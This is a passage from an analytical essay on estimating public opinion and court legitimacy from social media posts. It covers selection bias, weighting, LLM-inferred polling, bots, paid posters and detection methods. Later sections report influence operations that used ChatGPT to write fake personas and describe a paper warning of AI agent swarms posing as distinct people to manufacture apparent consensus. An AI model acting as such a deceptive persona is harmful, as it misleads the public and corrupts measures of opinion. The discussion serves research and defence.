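| X | 21 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Threads | 8 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Bluesky | 4 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Truth Social | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

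Much of the research on legitimacy and opinion used Twitter, now called X, which fewer than one in five American adults use. In 2026, 31% of adults under 30 used X, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over. Men were more likely to use it than women (23% against 14%), and college graduates were more likely to use it than people who had at most finished high school (22% against 14%). Adding smaller networks still leaves out most adults, because X, Threads, Bluesky and Truth Social together reached at most 36% of them in 2025, even if nobody used more than one.

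Republicans and Democrats use X about equally, but many users only read, so its political posts may still lean toward one party. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, to estimate who writes those posts. The estimate weights each respondent by how often they said they posted about politics, from 0 for "never" to 20 for several times a day. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of political posting on Twitter, as X was then called, was about 45 percentage points larger than Republican voters'. By 2024 Republicans had a small lead, although Democrats still slightly outnumbered them among users. Many Democrats had kept visiting the site but posted much less.

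The size of this swing is uncertain because few people in any survey post several times a day, so each of them strongly affects the estimate. Still, a swing of around 50 points would make most attempts to track opinion on the platform unreliable. Suppose that 80% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats accept a court's authority in both years, that voters of these two parties write all the posts, and that every post reflects its author's belief. If the Democratic share of posts is 45 points higher than the Republican share in 2020 and 5 points lower in 2024, the supportive share of posts rises from 44% to 56% even though nobody has changed their mind.

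People who post about politics also feel more strongly than those who don't. Törnberg measured the gap between how warmly respondents rated their own party and the other one, and found that posting on both Facebook and X rose steeply with this gap. People with mixed feelings posted least, and someone who takes it for granted that courts decide cases probably belongs in this group.

Users have meanwhile spread across different platforms. Törnberg found that the audience of "other" platforms, the ones the survey did not name, moved about 20 points towards the Democrats between 2020 and 2024. This is probably because Democrats left for networks such as Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads while Republicans returned from Truth Social to X. Researchers could combine posts from several networks to restore the balance, but the result would then depend on how many posts come from each.

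On each platform, a minority of users writes nearly everything. The Hill's *25 percent of adult Twitter users responsible for 97 percent of posts* describes a Pew study of American adults on Twitter. Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024) gives a similar Pew figure for TikTok, where the most active quarter of adult users made 98% of the public videos. These best-known figures are a few years old, but if X still follows this pattern, about 4.5% of American adults write almost everything that American adults post there. Counting each account once, however often it posts, stops the heaviest users from dominating the result but doesn't capture the views of people who never post.

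### What researchers can still collect

Twitter once let researchers download large numbers of tweets for free. X now charges for each post and caps purchases at 3 million posts a month for customers without an enterprise contract. It previously charged flat rates of $200 and $5,000 (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). By March 2026 the price was half a cent per post and one cent per user profile, according to TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026). At that rate, the 300,450 tweets in Liu and Lee's test of their legitimacy score would cost about $1,500. The billion tweets that O'Connor and colleagues compared with polls would cost $5 million and take nearly 28 years to download under the monthly cap.

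Researchers in Europe also have a legal route to platform data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to share data for research on "systemic risks". The European Commission says that researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, can already use it to study publicly available data. To get access to a platform's internal data, they must become "vetted researchers", which means they must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). Under the Act, these risks include harm to civic discourse and elections, so a study of how a platform's feed affects trust in courts might qualify, but a ministry or company that simply wants a legitimacy score probably would not.

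The vetting procedure opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported a day later that no researcher had yet obtained data this way. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that asked for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened and waited almost four months for an answer. The regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria, including proof of independence from commercial interests, even though two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on the procedure.

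These limits affect the quality of samples as well as their size. A researcher who can get only 20,000 posts has to choose them with search terms, and people who write "supreme court" differ from people who complain about "the judges".

### Why a large sample can still be wrong

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed exactly how size and selection combine in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). For the share of people who hold some belief,

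error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the share of people in the data who hold the belief minus the share in the whole population. The fraction of the population in the data is f. The standard deviation σ measures how much people differ in whether they hold the belief, and equals 0.49 when 60% hold it. The correlation ρ is between holding the belief and being in the data, measured across the population.

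The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. The covariance between holding the belief and being in the data equals f times the error. Dividing this covariance by the two standard deviations, σ and √(f(1 − f)), gives ρ, and rearranging gives Meng's formula. The formula holds for every dataset that records beliefs correctly, no matter why people are in it.

Suppose 100,000 of a country's 10 million adults post about a court, so f is 1%. With a correlation of only 0.02, the error is 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.49, or about 10 percentage points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which is also about 10 points when n is 25, so the 100,000 posters are about as informative as 25 people chosen at random. A researcher who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.3 points.

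A correlation of 0.02 can reflect a sizeable difference in behaviour. If 60% of adults accept the court and the posters split evenly, then 50,000 of the 6 million accepters have posted (0.83%), as have 50,000 of the 4 million rejecters (1.25%), so rejecters are one and a half times as likely to post. The correlation is tiny because almost everyone on both sides stays silent. Collecting more posts from the same people leaves f unchanged, and doubling the number of people at the same correlation only reduces the error from about 10 points to 7.

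*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley and colleagues, 2021) documents errors of this kind in real surveys. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a survey by Facebook and the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University collected about 250,000 answers a week. In May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with at least one vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. At its worst, it was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 answers every two weeks, was 14 points too high. An online panel run by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 answers a week but came close to the official figure because its participants were recruited more carefully.

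The respondents answered a direct question about a simple fact, so none of this error came from misread posts. The researchers could measure the error because health authorities count vaccine doses.

### Weighting by group

The Facebook survey did weight its answers by age and sex. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MrP), which pollsters have used since the 1990s, is more thorough. It models opinion within demographic groups and then weights the groups by their size in the census. In an invented example with two age groups, a researcher has found 1,000 people who posted about a court:

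| Age group | Share of the population | People in the sample | Posters who accept the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 40% | 800 | 40% |
| 45 and over | 60% | 200 | 70% |

Of the 1,000 posters, 320 younger people and 140 older people accept the court, or 46% in total. But younger people make up 80% of the sample and only 40% of the population. Post-stratification corrects for this by multiplying each group's acceptance rate by its share of the population and adding the results, which gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 58%.

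With two groups, the researcher can use the shares in the sample. Polls that divide people by state, sex, age, ethnicity, education, income and past vote can have more than 100,000 groups, and most of these contain no posters. The multilevel regression can estimate even the empty groups, because it estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the chance that someone accepts the court, then adds up these effects for every combination. If a group has few posters, the model pulls its estimate towards that of similar groups. Suppose all four posters in one small group accept the court, but 60% of similar people do. A simple version of the model treats the 60% like 16 extra respondents and arrives at (4 + 9.6) / 20, or 68%, which is more believable than 100%.

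MrP assumes that posters and non-posters in the same group hold the same views on average, which statisticians call ignorability. If that holds, the answer in the example is 58%. But suppose that in both age groups, people who accept the court are half as likely to post as people who reject it. The odds of acceptance in each age group are then twice the odds among its posters, so the true shares are 57% of younger people and 82% of older people, rather than 40% and 70%. The national figure is 72%, so the weighted estimate is 14 points too low even though weighting has fully corrected the age imbalance. If accepters are instead twice as likely to post, perhaps because critics are afraid to speak, the true figure is 42%, and nothing in the posts would show which figure is right.

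Dividing people into finer groups can help if the extra characteristics explain both who posts and what they believe. Past vote is useful in election polls for this reason. When posting depends on the belief itself, finer demographic groups can't fully correct the bias.

### Polling Twitter users about the 2020 election

For *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2025; published in Royal Society Open Science in March 2026), Cerina and Duch collected about 3 million tweets that mentioned Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 presidential election. They used GPT-3.5 to infer the state, sex, age, ethnicity, education, income, and 2016 and 2020 votes of 4,459 users, based on ten tweets and the profile of each user. This produced a table like one from a survey, but with the LLM's inferences in place of respondents' answers.

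Nobody knew the users' real characteristics, so Cerina and Duch compared the LLM's answers with those of paid workers who read the same profiles. For the 2020 vote, the LLM and the workers gave the same answer for about 81% of 3,537 users and rarely disagreed about which major party someone supported. Of the 2,197 people whom workers labelled as Democratic voters, the LLM labelled only 50 as Republican voters. But workers expected 354 people not to vote, and the LLM gave the same answer for only 71 of them. People who don't take a side were hard to recognise, as were neutral opinions in Joseph and colleagues' comparison of tweets and surveys.

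The demographic labels differed more. Cerina and Duch calculated how the labels for a sample of 1,000 people would change if the LLM replaced a human labeller, compared with using a second human who agreed closely with the first. The LLM would put 590 more people in households with incomes above $100,000 and label 183 more as college graduates. The human labellers may have been wrong in some of these cases. But weighting depends on these labels, so putting hundreds of people in the wrong groups would give many opinions the wrong weight.

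Cerina and Duch then corrected for how they had found their users. Everyone in the sample had tweeted about a candidate, and one candidate's supporters may have been more likely to do so than the other's. They adapted a method that the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng developed for rare events. It uses the national level of support to calculate how over- or under-represented each side is. In the earlier example of a country where 60% of people accept the government but only 43% of posters do, accepters are half as likely to post as other people, so the correction doubles the odds in every group. In a region where 50% of posters accept the government, the odds rise from 1 to 2, which gives an estimate of 67%.

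This correction needs the national figure as an input, which Cerina and Duch took from FiveThirtyEight, a website that averaged polls and forecast elections. Their method estimates how states differ but relies on polls for the national total. The correction also assumes that each side's tendency to post is roughly the same everywhere, and it can overshoot when part of the imbalance comes from demographic differences that the weighting already removes. In simulations designed around this kind of selection, it reduced the extra bias relative to random sampling from about 9 percentage points to 1.5.

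For the real election, the Twitter estimates of a state's margin between the two parties were typically off by 6 points, compared with 5 for FiveThirtyEight's forecast. Both overestimated the Democrats. The Twitter estimates correlated with the actual state results at 0.99, but a high correlation is expected because most states vote much as they did last time. Adding the true national change to each state's 2016 result gives the same correlation and an error of only 3 points, though nobody knew the national change before the election. Predicting which states will move more than others is harder. The Twitter estimates explained 22% of the differences between states in how much the Democratic vote changed, and a little over 40% for the Republican vote. FiveThirtyEight's forecast explained about 60% for both.

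In a second version, Cerina and Duch used 30,154 users but gave the LLM only five tweets for each. The sample was almost seven times as large, but the typical error rose from 6 to 10 points. The 90% intervals should have contained the true margin in nine states out of ten. They did so in 14% of states, compared with 65% in the smaller sample. The larger sample had narrowed the intervals even though the LLM's labels were less accurate.

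GPT-3.5's training data ran until September 2021, so it may have included the election result. Cerina and Duch argue that this would hardly affect the model's labels when it labels one person at a time, but they can't rule it out.

### PoSSUM and the 2024 election

A live test avoids this problem. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) describes five polls of X users conducted during the 2024 presidential campaign with a version of GPT-4o. The model's training had ended in October 2023, so its training data could not have included the result or Kamala Harris replacing Biden as the Democratic candidate.

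Each poll began with searches for recent posts. Half of the search allowance went to posts that named a candidate. The other half went to trending topics, to reach people who seldom discuss politics. A program then removed accounts with no stated location and people it had already polled recently. The LLM judged from each remaining profile whether the account belonged to a real person and which state the person lived in. These judgements can be wrong, but they cost little and remove many news outlets and organisations.

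The LLM next guessed each person's sex, age, ethnicity, income and 2020 vote from the profile and usually a single post, and the program discarded anyone whose quota was already full. The program then downloaded more posts from the remaining users, with twice as many for people found through trending topics because their politics were harder to guess. The LLM completed a questionnaire on each user's behalf, writing an explanation before it chose each answer. Cerina asked about vote choice in four ways and took the majority answer.

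The LLM also gave every answer a speculation score, from 0 if the posts and profile clearly supported it to 100 if they contained no relevant information. MrP then turned the completed questionnaires into state and national estimates. Unlike the study of 2020, this one did not use a correction tied to polling averages. Its MrP model relied heavily on people's inferred 2020 vote and on how each state had voted before.

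The final poll ran from 17 to 26 October 2024 and included 1,054 X users. It predicted the winner correctly in 50 of 51 contests, missing only Nevada, and gave the Republicans a 65% chance of winning the presidency. This is a good result for a small poll, and Cerina and Duch estimate that collecting the posts for such a poll costs only about $200.

The 50 out of 51 should be compared with the 45 that someone would have got right by predicting that every state would vote as it did in 2020. Only six states changed hands in 2024, all from the Democrats to the Republicans, so predicting a small national shift toward the Republicans was enough to call most of them correctly. Among the seven most competitive states, PoSSUM's typical error was only about 3 points, but it could not rank them by their Republican margin.

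Across all states, the typical error in the margin was 7.3 points. The 90% intervals contained the true result 61% of the time. Cerina compared PoSSUM with other pollsters' last polls, using only the states each pollster had covered.

| Pollster | PoSSUM's typical error minus the pollster's (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| CNN/SSRS | −3.3 |
| Washington Post/George Mason University | −1.8 |
| YouGov | −1.1 |
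| New York Times/Siena | −0.5 |
| Marist | −0.5 |
| Morning Consult | +0.6 |
| Trafalgar | +0.7 |
| Emerson | +1.4 |
| ActiVote | +2.1 |
| AtlasIntel | +2.2 |

Overall, PoSSUM's error was about the same as the average pollster's. Most of the highly rated pollsters underestimated Trump by more than PoSSUM did, but part of this advantage may be luck. In a model that combined all five polls, PoSSUM overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and Cornel West by 3. Cerina thinks the excess support for West came mostly from the Democrats' share, which would have hidden some of the poll's bias against Trump.

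PoSSUM did worst on groups that the LLM had trouble identifying. Other polls suggested that the Republican margin among Hispanic voters had risen by 19 points since 2020, but PoSSUM estimated a rise of only 1 point. Cerina suspects that the LLM classified some conservative Hispanic users as white because it associated Hispanic voters with Democrats. That error would be especially damaging for MrP, because the LLM would have used people's opinions to assign them to groups. The Hispanic group would then look too Democratic even if Hispanic users of every opinion were equally likely to post.

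### How much came from the posts

Of the 4,982 users in the five polls, 2,814 had a speculation score above 80 for at least one important answer, which meant that their posts and profiles contained almost no information about that answer. Excluding these users made the estimates worse, partly because only 377 users remained in the final poll.

Cerina concludes that the LLM's guesses contain useful information. This is plausible, because a model trained on a lot of text about American voters can make a reasonable guess about the vote of someone whose profile mentions a small town, a truck and grandchildren, even if the person never mentions voting. But such a guess reflects voters of that type in the training data more than this person in October 2024. Cerina accepts that an LLM might have done as well with only demographic descriptions, and leaves the question open.

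Comparing changes over time could help answer this question, since old training data can't reveal a new shift in opinion. PoSSUM's five polls did not clearly follow the movements in other polls. Cerina calls this test inconclusive because the polls were few and small and the benchmark was noisy, and YouGov's polls did little better. However, researchers studying legitimacy often use posts solely to follow changes.

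The exercise would also be hard to repeat. Later versions of GPT-4o too often refused to infer personal characteristics from social media data, so Cerina used the older version throughout the campaign. Newer LLMs would probably be more accurate, but they may also refuse the task, and their training data may include the result of the 2024 election.

### What carries over to legitimacy

Cerina and Duch expect their approach to work for many opinions besides voting, as long as people express the opinion online often and clearly enough and an LLM can infer the characteristics that affect who posts. The researcher also needs detailed census data and, for the correction, an outside estimate of the national total. Cerina and Duch warn of "fatal" selection, where people avoid a subject so thoroughly that no weighting can help, and mention extreme political positions and self-censorship as examples.

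American elections satisfy most of these conditions. People constantly post about candidates, and many say whom they support. But most people never say whether they think a court has the right to decide, so an LLM that has to fill in the answer will often be guessing. It may infer that a user who attacks the court's latest ruling also rejects its authority, and so repeat the confusion between specific and diffuse support in every row of the table. Many countries, probably including some where the government's legitimacy is most in doubt, also lack detailed and recent census data.

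Voting is also easier to estimate because a person's last vote strongly predicts the next one, and official results show how many people in each state voted for each party. PoSSUM could therefore set quotas for past vote and weight by it. No official record shows how many people accepted a court's authority four years ago. Researchers can use party support as a substitute where opinions of the court follow party lines, but it does little to identify the many people who dislike a ruling and accept the court anyway. In countries with rigged elections, the official results are unreliable.

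An election result also exposes a faulty method, as in the dispute over the German election of 2009. Without such a check, a legitimacy score that is 10 points off can stay wrong for years.

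## Bots, paid posters and influence operations

Weighting can correct for real people who are missing or over-represented, but not for posts that no member of the public wrote of their own accord. Some of these posts come from bots, which are accounts controlled by software, and others from people paid to post. Many belong to influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to change public opinion, or what it appears to be, while hiding who is behind them.

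Suppose 1,000 people each write one post about a court, and 400 of the posts support it. An agency then plants 200 supportive posts. Now 600 of 1,200 posts are supportive, so the share rises from 40% to 50%, although only one post in six is fake. If s is the supportive share of the real posts and r is the number of planted supportive posts per real post, then

observed share = (s + r) / (1 + r)

The effect of planted posts depends on their ratio to real ones. During an election, 200 planted posts among millions would have almost no effect. For a court that attracts 100 real posts in a quiet week, 20 planted posts expressing the same view can raise that view's share from 40% to 50%. People seldom write about a court's right to decide, so a study of that subject would be especially easy to distort.

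Counting each account once helps in some cases:

| Source of the 200 planted posts | Supportive share, by post | Supportive share, by account |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 50% | 40% |
| 20 accounts | 50% | 41% |
| 200 accounts | 50% | 50% |

Averaging by account, so that each account counts equally, nearly removes the influence of a few accounts that post very often, but it doesn't help if an agency uses a separate account for every post.

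### Cheerleaders in Zhanggong

The most detailed evidence on paid posters comes from emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in December 2014 from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 468,000 people. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts that the writers had sent in as proof of completed assignments. The Chinese public calls such writers the "50 cent party" after a rumoured fee per post, but the emails contain no evidence of one. More than 200 government agencies, including the district's tax and sports bureaus, supplied 99.3% of the posts. People wrote the posts by hand, and the researchers looked for signs of bots but found none.

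None of the posts in a random sample of 200 argued with the government's critics, although journalists and academics had mostly assumed that these writers did. About 80% of the whole set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% was uncontroversial praise or suggestions. The posts came in bursts. Right after riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the district produced 1,100 posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim is to distract people from events that could lead to protests, although they couldn't measure whether it works.

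The researchers found a similar mix of posts from suspected government accounts in a random sample of 100 other counties. To check their suspicions, they sent account holders a friendly private message asking whether they had experience with "public opinion guidance", the official term. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected government writers said yes, as did 57% of writers identified in the leak, but only 19% of other users.

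King and colleagues' best-known figure, 448 million fabricated posts a year, is much less certain. The leak from Zhanggong district contained 30,215 posts from one year. They multiplied this by about five because they had found five times as many suspicious accounts in the district as the emails mentioned. That gave 0.53 posts per internet user in the district, a rate they extended first to the province and then to China. But they used two different figures for the province's internet users, multiplying by about 20 million and later dividing by 14.7 million, which raises the total. Applying the district's rate directly to China's 618 million internet users gives about 328 million posts, though both totals assume that Zhanggong is typical.

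By the paper's estimate, more than half of the posts appeared on government websites. The other 212 million would be about one in 380 posts on commercial platforms. The paper gives one in 178, but that ratio uses all 448 million posts, including those on government websites. If the government spread the 212 million evenly and all were counted as supportive, they would raise the share of supportive posts from 40% to less than 40.2%. The effect could be far larger during a burst of posting or on a government forum.

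A tribute to martyrs makes no claim about a court, so a search for the court's name would probably miss it, and a careful coder would mark it "no judgement". A program that scores the tone of posts from a whole country, as Liu and Lee's did, could easily count it as support. Distraction may also affect careful studies if it stops real people from writing criticism, which would then be missing along with whatever censors delete.

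King and colleagues also examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50 cent party. About 65% argued about politics or taunted foreign countries, and only 5% were cheerleading, almost the reverse of the proportions in the leaked posts. A classifier trained on these accusations to filter out paid posts would instead remove posts by sincere nationalists and keep the government's.

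### Russian bots on busy days

*Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022) examines when 1,516 pro-government bots on Russian Twitter became more active between 2015 and 2018. On the 24 days when opposition leaders and sympathetic media tweeted at least five times as much as usual, each bot posted about one extra tweet on average. On days when at least 1,000 people joined a street protest, the increase was only about a quarter of a tweet. The bots also retweeted a wider range of accounts on both kinds of days, perhaps to bury news about the opposition. They mentioned President Putin more often when the opposition was busy online, but less often during street protests.

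Together, the 1,516 bots posted about 1,500 extra tweets on each day of high opposition activity. Stukal and colleagues consider this a lower limit because they included only bots they had identified with high confidence. Another estimate puts the number of pro-government bots at around 30,000.

The timing of planted posts matters more for a legitimacy score than their volume. A steady stream would distort the level of support but might leave the trend visible, whereas posts planted in response to a scandal can make a fall in support look like a rise. Suppose a scandal lowers the real share of posts supporting a court from 40% to 30%, and an agency responds by planting 200 supportive posts for every 1,000 real ones. The observed share then rises from 40% to 42%.

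Among the bots in Russian political Twitter, 27% were pro-government, 49% were neutral and 24% seemed friendly to the government's opponents. A researcher therefore can't assume that bots always make a government look more popular.

### Posing as another country's critics

Some operations fake public discontent in other countries. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write comments posing as ordinary Americans angry about AI data centres raising their electricity bills. The operators likely worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students and mothers, to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about the failures of American policy.

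OpenAI has a stake in this subject, since it depends on data centres and a related group of accounts was attacking the company. But it acknowledges in its report that the operators were exploiting concerns that many Americans really have. The posts are therefore hard to remove from a count, because a fake complaint about an electricity bill looks like a real one. A filter that removed all such complaints would mostly remove sincere opinion.

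OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The plan included spreading negative comments, stirring up anger about the cost of living, and sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's documents described a wider programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. This is consistent with a 2023 case in which the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad.

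### Why detectors flag so many humans

For years, social scientists mostly looked for bots with a tool called Botometer. It combines more than 1,000 features of an account, such as its profile, contacts, posting times and language, into a score from 0 to 1, according to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, which used it on tweets about COVID-19. Researchers choose a cut-off, often 0.5, and treat every account scoring above it as a bot.

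When bots are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more humans than bots. Suppose 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of humans. It flags 400 of the 500 bots and 950 of the 9,500 humans, so only 400 of the 1,350 flagged accounts, about 30%, are bots.

Removing all the flagged accounts may still improve an estimate. If 40% of the humans and all of the bots support the court, 43% of accounts support it. If the detector wrongly flags supporters and critics at the same rate, removing the flagged accounts lowers this to 40.7%, close to the true 40%. But critics may look more like bots, perhaps because they repost the same protest hashtag all day. If the detector flags about 13% of critics and 5% of supporters, it again flags about 950 humans in total, but 42.9% of the remaining accounts support the court. The error is then almost as large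 as before the removal, even though four-fifths of the bots are gone.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on 4,134 accounts, most of which should have been easy to classify. The sample included members of the German parliament and the US Congress, mostly self-declared bots, and accounts that Botometer's own developers had labelled. The researchers collected scores daily for three months in 2019 and adjusted the results to a population in which 15% of accounts were bots. With a cut-off of 0.76, taken from an earlier study, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. When the humans were all German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Most of the politicians it wrongly flagged had hardly tweeted.

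The scores also changed from day to day. About 27% of the bots in the largest new set scored above the cut-off on at least one day and below it on another, so a study's results could depend on when researchers ran the tool.

Politicians are not typical users, and a later version of Botometer performed better. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* gives that version a test score of 0.99, where 1 means it ranks every bot above every human. But a result like this comes from testing on accounts similar to those it was trained on, so it does not show how many flagged accounts will be real bots when the accounts use another language or the bots are designed to look human.

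Stukal and colleagues point out that Botometer and a rival tool called DeBot also couldn't classify past activity, because they had to query Twitter about each account at the time of the study. At X's March 2026 prices, retrieving one profile and 200 posts for each of 10,000 accounts would cost about $10,000.

No single tool seems to have replaced Botometer. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already noted a move towards methods that look for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar behaviour, which researchers can use on posts they have already collected. Others ask an LLM to judge whether a profile belongs to a real person, as PoSSUM did. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies' own investigations. Outside researchers can't check most of the companies' conclusions because only the companies can see what an operator typed into their chatbots.

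### Personas written by AI

Looking for accounts that behave alike works well against bots that repeat one message, but *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns that it will work badly against AI swarms. These are groups of AI agents that coordinate while each plays a different person, with its own slang, photographs and posting times. They can test many versions of a message and keep the ones that get the best response. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus", in which people see what looks like widespread agreement and adjust their own views to match. The paper lists courts, electoral commissions and statistics bureaus among the institutions that coordinated efforts to spread doubt could undermine.

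The article mainly describes what the technology makes possible and does not document an actual swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, reserves the term for agents that keep identities or roles over time, adapt to feedback and act with some autonomy. A campaign that uses AI to run many accounts doesn't necessarily meet this definition, and those in OpenAI's reports seem not to, since their operators requested comments in batches and directed the campaigns themselves. But the components of a swarm already exist, so the lack of a well-documented case may only mean that nobody has detected one.

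A count of posts can become misleading long before swarms become autonomous. Zhanggong needed staff in more than 200 agencies to write its posts. One person with an LLM can now produce 200 comments, each in a different voice, without the repeated phrases that would make them easy to find.

There is less evidence that such operations change minds. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that LLMs remove the limits on labour and quality that held this campaign back, and point to laboratory studies in which LLMs changed deeply held beliefs. However, participants in these studies had agreed to read what the model wrote, whereas a fake account has to find readers first.

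Many influence operations reach few people. The YouTube videos OpenAI found from the apparent campaign against Takaichi had at most four views, and the posts on X typically had no likes or replies. The most popular meme it found had 108 views. Another operation used AI to make short videos, and its main Africa-focused X account had 172 followers (OpenAI, 2025). Some operations have large audiences. The main Telegram channel of Rybar, a Russian network, has about 1.4 million subscribers. AI-written Rybar posts from the same batch received anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, a difference OpenAI attributes mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

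These cases probably make influence operations look weaker than they are, because AI companies can report only the ones they catch. Operators also switch between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic exposed to an actor whose earlier campaign OpenAI had disrupted. But some of the evidence for the scale of the Chinese programme comes from the operators' own status reports, and operators have a reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

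### Why an unread post still counts

An influence operation can change minds only if people read its posts, but it can distort a count of posts as long as a researcher's search finds them. A post with no views adds as much to the count as one with a million. Evidence that influence operations fail to persuade people therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who measures opinion from posts.

Researchers could weight each post by its views or likes. This would reduce the influence of unread posts, but it would also give most of the weight to a few popular accounts, and operators can fake likes. The result would describe what people saw, which is useful for studying propaganda but doesn't show what they believe.

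### Once a score matters

Nobody had much reason to manipulate Liu and Lee's legitimacy score, because no decision depended on it. If a ministry began to set a court's budget by the share of posts that were supportive, the court's press office would gain from planting praise, and anyone who wanted to weaken the court would gain from planting attacks. Any past accuracy would then be a poor guide to the score's reliability, because it would date from a time when nobody was trying to change the score.

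Cruder measures have already created such incentives. The Kremlin told Russia's regional governors to give more attention to social media, and Stukal and colleagues report that staff who lacked the necessary skills used bots to inflate their activity figures. The writers in Zhanggong had assignments to complete, so they also had a reason to post whether or not anyone believed what they wrote.

Someone can also manufacture a published index. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute publishes a "sovereignty index" that presents Russia favourably. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The website also listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on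 Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to Brandt's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that the institute "strongly rejects" a similar account in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. OpenAI could not determine how the institute is connected to the operators in Russia. The institute's audience was small, but a researcher who combines published indices automatically might include its index without noticing where it came from.

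Keeping a score's formula secret would make the score harder to manipulate, but it would also stop outsiders from checking whether the score's owner had chosen the model and prompt that gave the most convenient answer.

### Defences and anonymous speakers

idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), a press release about the article on AI swarms, lists several of its proposals. They include looking for statistically unlikely coordination, offering people ways to verify themselves that protect their privacy, and limiting the money that fake engagement can earn. Platforms would have to carry out most of these, but researchers can use similar methods on their own data.

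Coordination is often easy to detect, but coordinated posts can be sincere. If two strangers each shared five of a week's 1,000 news stories at random, the chance that they would choose the same five would be about one in 8 trillion. People don't choose at random, though. Members of a tenants' union may all post the same text about a rent law ruling because the union asked them to, and each may agree with all of it. A strict detector would remove their posts but miss AI personas that vary their wording and timing.

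Giving less weight to new accounts makes fake ones less useful, at least until operators buy old accounts or create new ones years in advance. But it also gives less weight to real people who have just joined. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 real posters have new accounts, perhaps because they want to criticise the court anonymously, and only 10% of them support it. For overall support to be 40%, about 53% of the other 700 must support it. If every new account, including the 200 fake ones, counts for a tenth of an old one, the estimate is 52%, which is further from the true 40% than the 50% produced by weighting all accounts equally.

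A panel of verified people solves more of the problem. Researchers recruit a fixed group, confirm who they are and follow only their posts, so new fake accounts have no effect. But people who fear losing their jobs or being arrested are unlikely to join, and those who do may write more carefully. An independent body could confirm that each account belongs to a different real person without telling researchers or the platform who that person is. This would limit how many accounts each person has, but a critic would still have to trust that body with her identity. The check would also fail against a government that tells its employees what to write. Of the 498 Weibo accounts that King and colleagues found in the leak, 59% were ordinary accounts that also carried posts about things like children and sports, and apparently belonged to real people.

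A researcher can also leave every account in the data and report how far fake posts could shift the result. If 600 of 1,200 posts are supportive and up to 120 may be fake, the supportive share of genuine posts could be anywhere from 44%, if all 120 are fake and supportive, to 56%, if all 120 are fake and critical. This method excludes no anonymous speakers, but the researcher still has to defend the limit of 120, and anyone paid to change the score will try to exceed it.

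## Censorship, fear and state monitoring

Planted posts add false opinions to the record. A government can also distort the record by deleting real posts, or by frightening people into writing nothing or the opposite of what they think. In the identity that links belief to posts, deletion changes the ratio of survival rates and silence changes the ratio of speaking rates. Preference falsification, in which people publicly state a view they don't hold because of social or political pressure, violates the identity's assumption that people write what they believe.

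### What Chinese censors delete

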